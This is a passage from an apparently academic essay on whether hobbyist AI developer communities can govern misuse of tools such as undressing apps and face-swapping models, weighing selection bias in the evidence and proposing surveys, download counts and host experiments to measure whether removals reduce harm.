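Seven cases are too few to settle which conditions matter, because five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover at most seven. Ostrom could check whether the failed cases she studied had the same features as the successful ones, but nobody has assembled a comparable set of hobbyist AI communities that had the same opportunities for misuse and never made a rule.

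The known cases are also unusual. Reporters write about a tool when it has hurt someone, so press coverage makes self-governance look worse than it is. Academic research may make it look better than it is. Widder and colleagues, for example, chose to study a project whose leaders had taken a stand on misuse. These biases may not cancel out, because they affect different projects.

Restraint is hardest to find when developers don't announce it. If 100 people build an undressing app and 80 decide not to release it, a reporter who searches for such apps will find the other 20 and no sign of restraint. Leahy's decision is famous only because he announced his model before he decided to withhold it. Ostrom describes a similar mistake among policy analysts, who often assumed that a community had no property rules if they could find no legal document.

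This objection is fair to developers, but it does much less to show that their norms work, because the public can still download the other 20 apps. Restraint by most developers prevents harm mainly when a tool is so hard to build that very few people could publish it.

Researchers could look for restraint by asking developers in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to release. Developers would probably exaggerate their scruples, so it would help to check their answers against projects' version histories, which record when a developer removed a function or added a filter.

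Harm may also be low because people lack the ability to cause it, as is probably the case in amateur biology. Software disclosure suggests what can happen when ability increases. Once AI made flaws easier to find, the curl project stopped handling minor ones in private. This could happen without anyone ceasing to believe in the old norm, because the norm had depended on few people being able to find flaws. The same may be true of some norms in biology.

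### What would show that extra effort matters

Even if copies survive, supporters of filters and removals can argue that an extra hour of effort will deter casual users. As with the face-swapping filter, this works only if those users have to make the effort themselves. If people who give up on making a fake nude of someone they know after a removal can ask a stranger to make it, some will still get the picture. Regular posters on the 4chan request board already take such requests, some for free. A measure that makes a tool harder to use therefore needs to affect the people who take requests too, or it may mostly increase the number of requests they get.

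Removal can also make a tool easier to find. A participant in Widder and colleagues' study recalled that when GitHub took down a project popular with music pirates, its code spread widely. Such publicity would matter less for an obscure tool that a host removes without a public fight.

Nobody has measured the added effort directly. Researchers could ask people with no technical experience to find a working copy of a banned tool, without using it, and record how many succeed within an hour. Running this test before and after a removal would show whether the removal made the tool harder for beginners to find. Researchers would need an ethics board's approval and would have to keep the locations of the copies secret.

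Counts of available likeness models would help if they covered more than one site. Hawkins and colleagues examined these models on Civitai and Hugging Face before the ban, so someone could repeat their search on both sites and add the archive that now holds many deleted models. Download counts would be more informative than file counts, since models that nobody downloads do little damage. Only the hosts have complete download records, and the archive has no obvious reason to share its records.

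Hosts could learn more by running experiments. GitHub, for example, could put a warning page in front of a random half of borderline face-swapping projects and compare their downloads with those of the other half. Any difference would be due to the warning page, apart from chance and people switching from one group of projects to the other. GitHub could not ethically leave up an app made for undressing people just for comparison.

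Download counts are still only an indirect measure of harm. The most useful evidence would come from regular surveys that ask a random sample of people, including teenagers, whether anyone has made a sexual fake of them. These surveys would capture pictures made with a copied model or by a stranger on a request board, which a count on any single site would miss. Many victims never find out, though, and growing awareness could raise the number who say yes even if abuse stayed the same.
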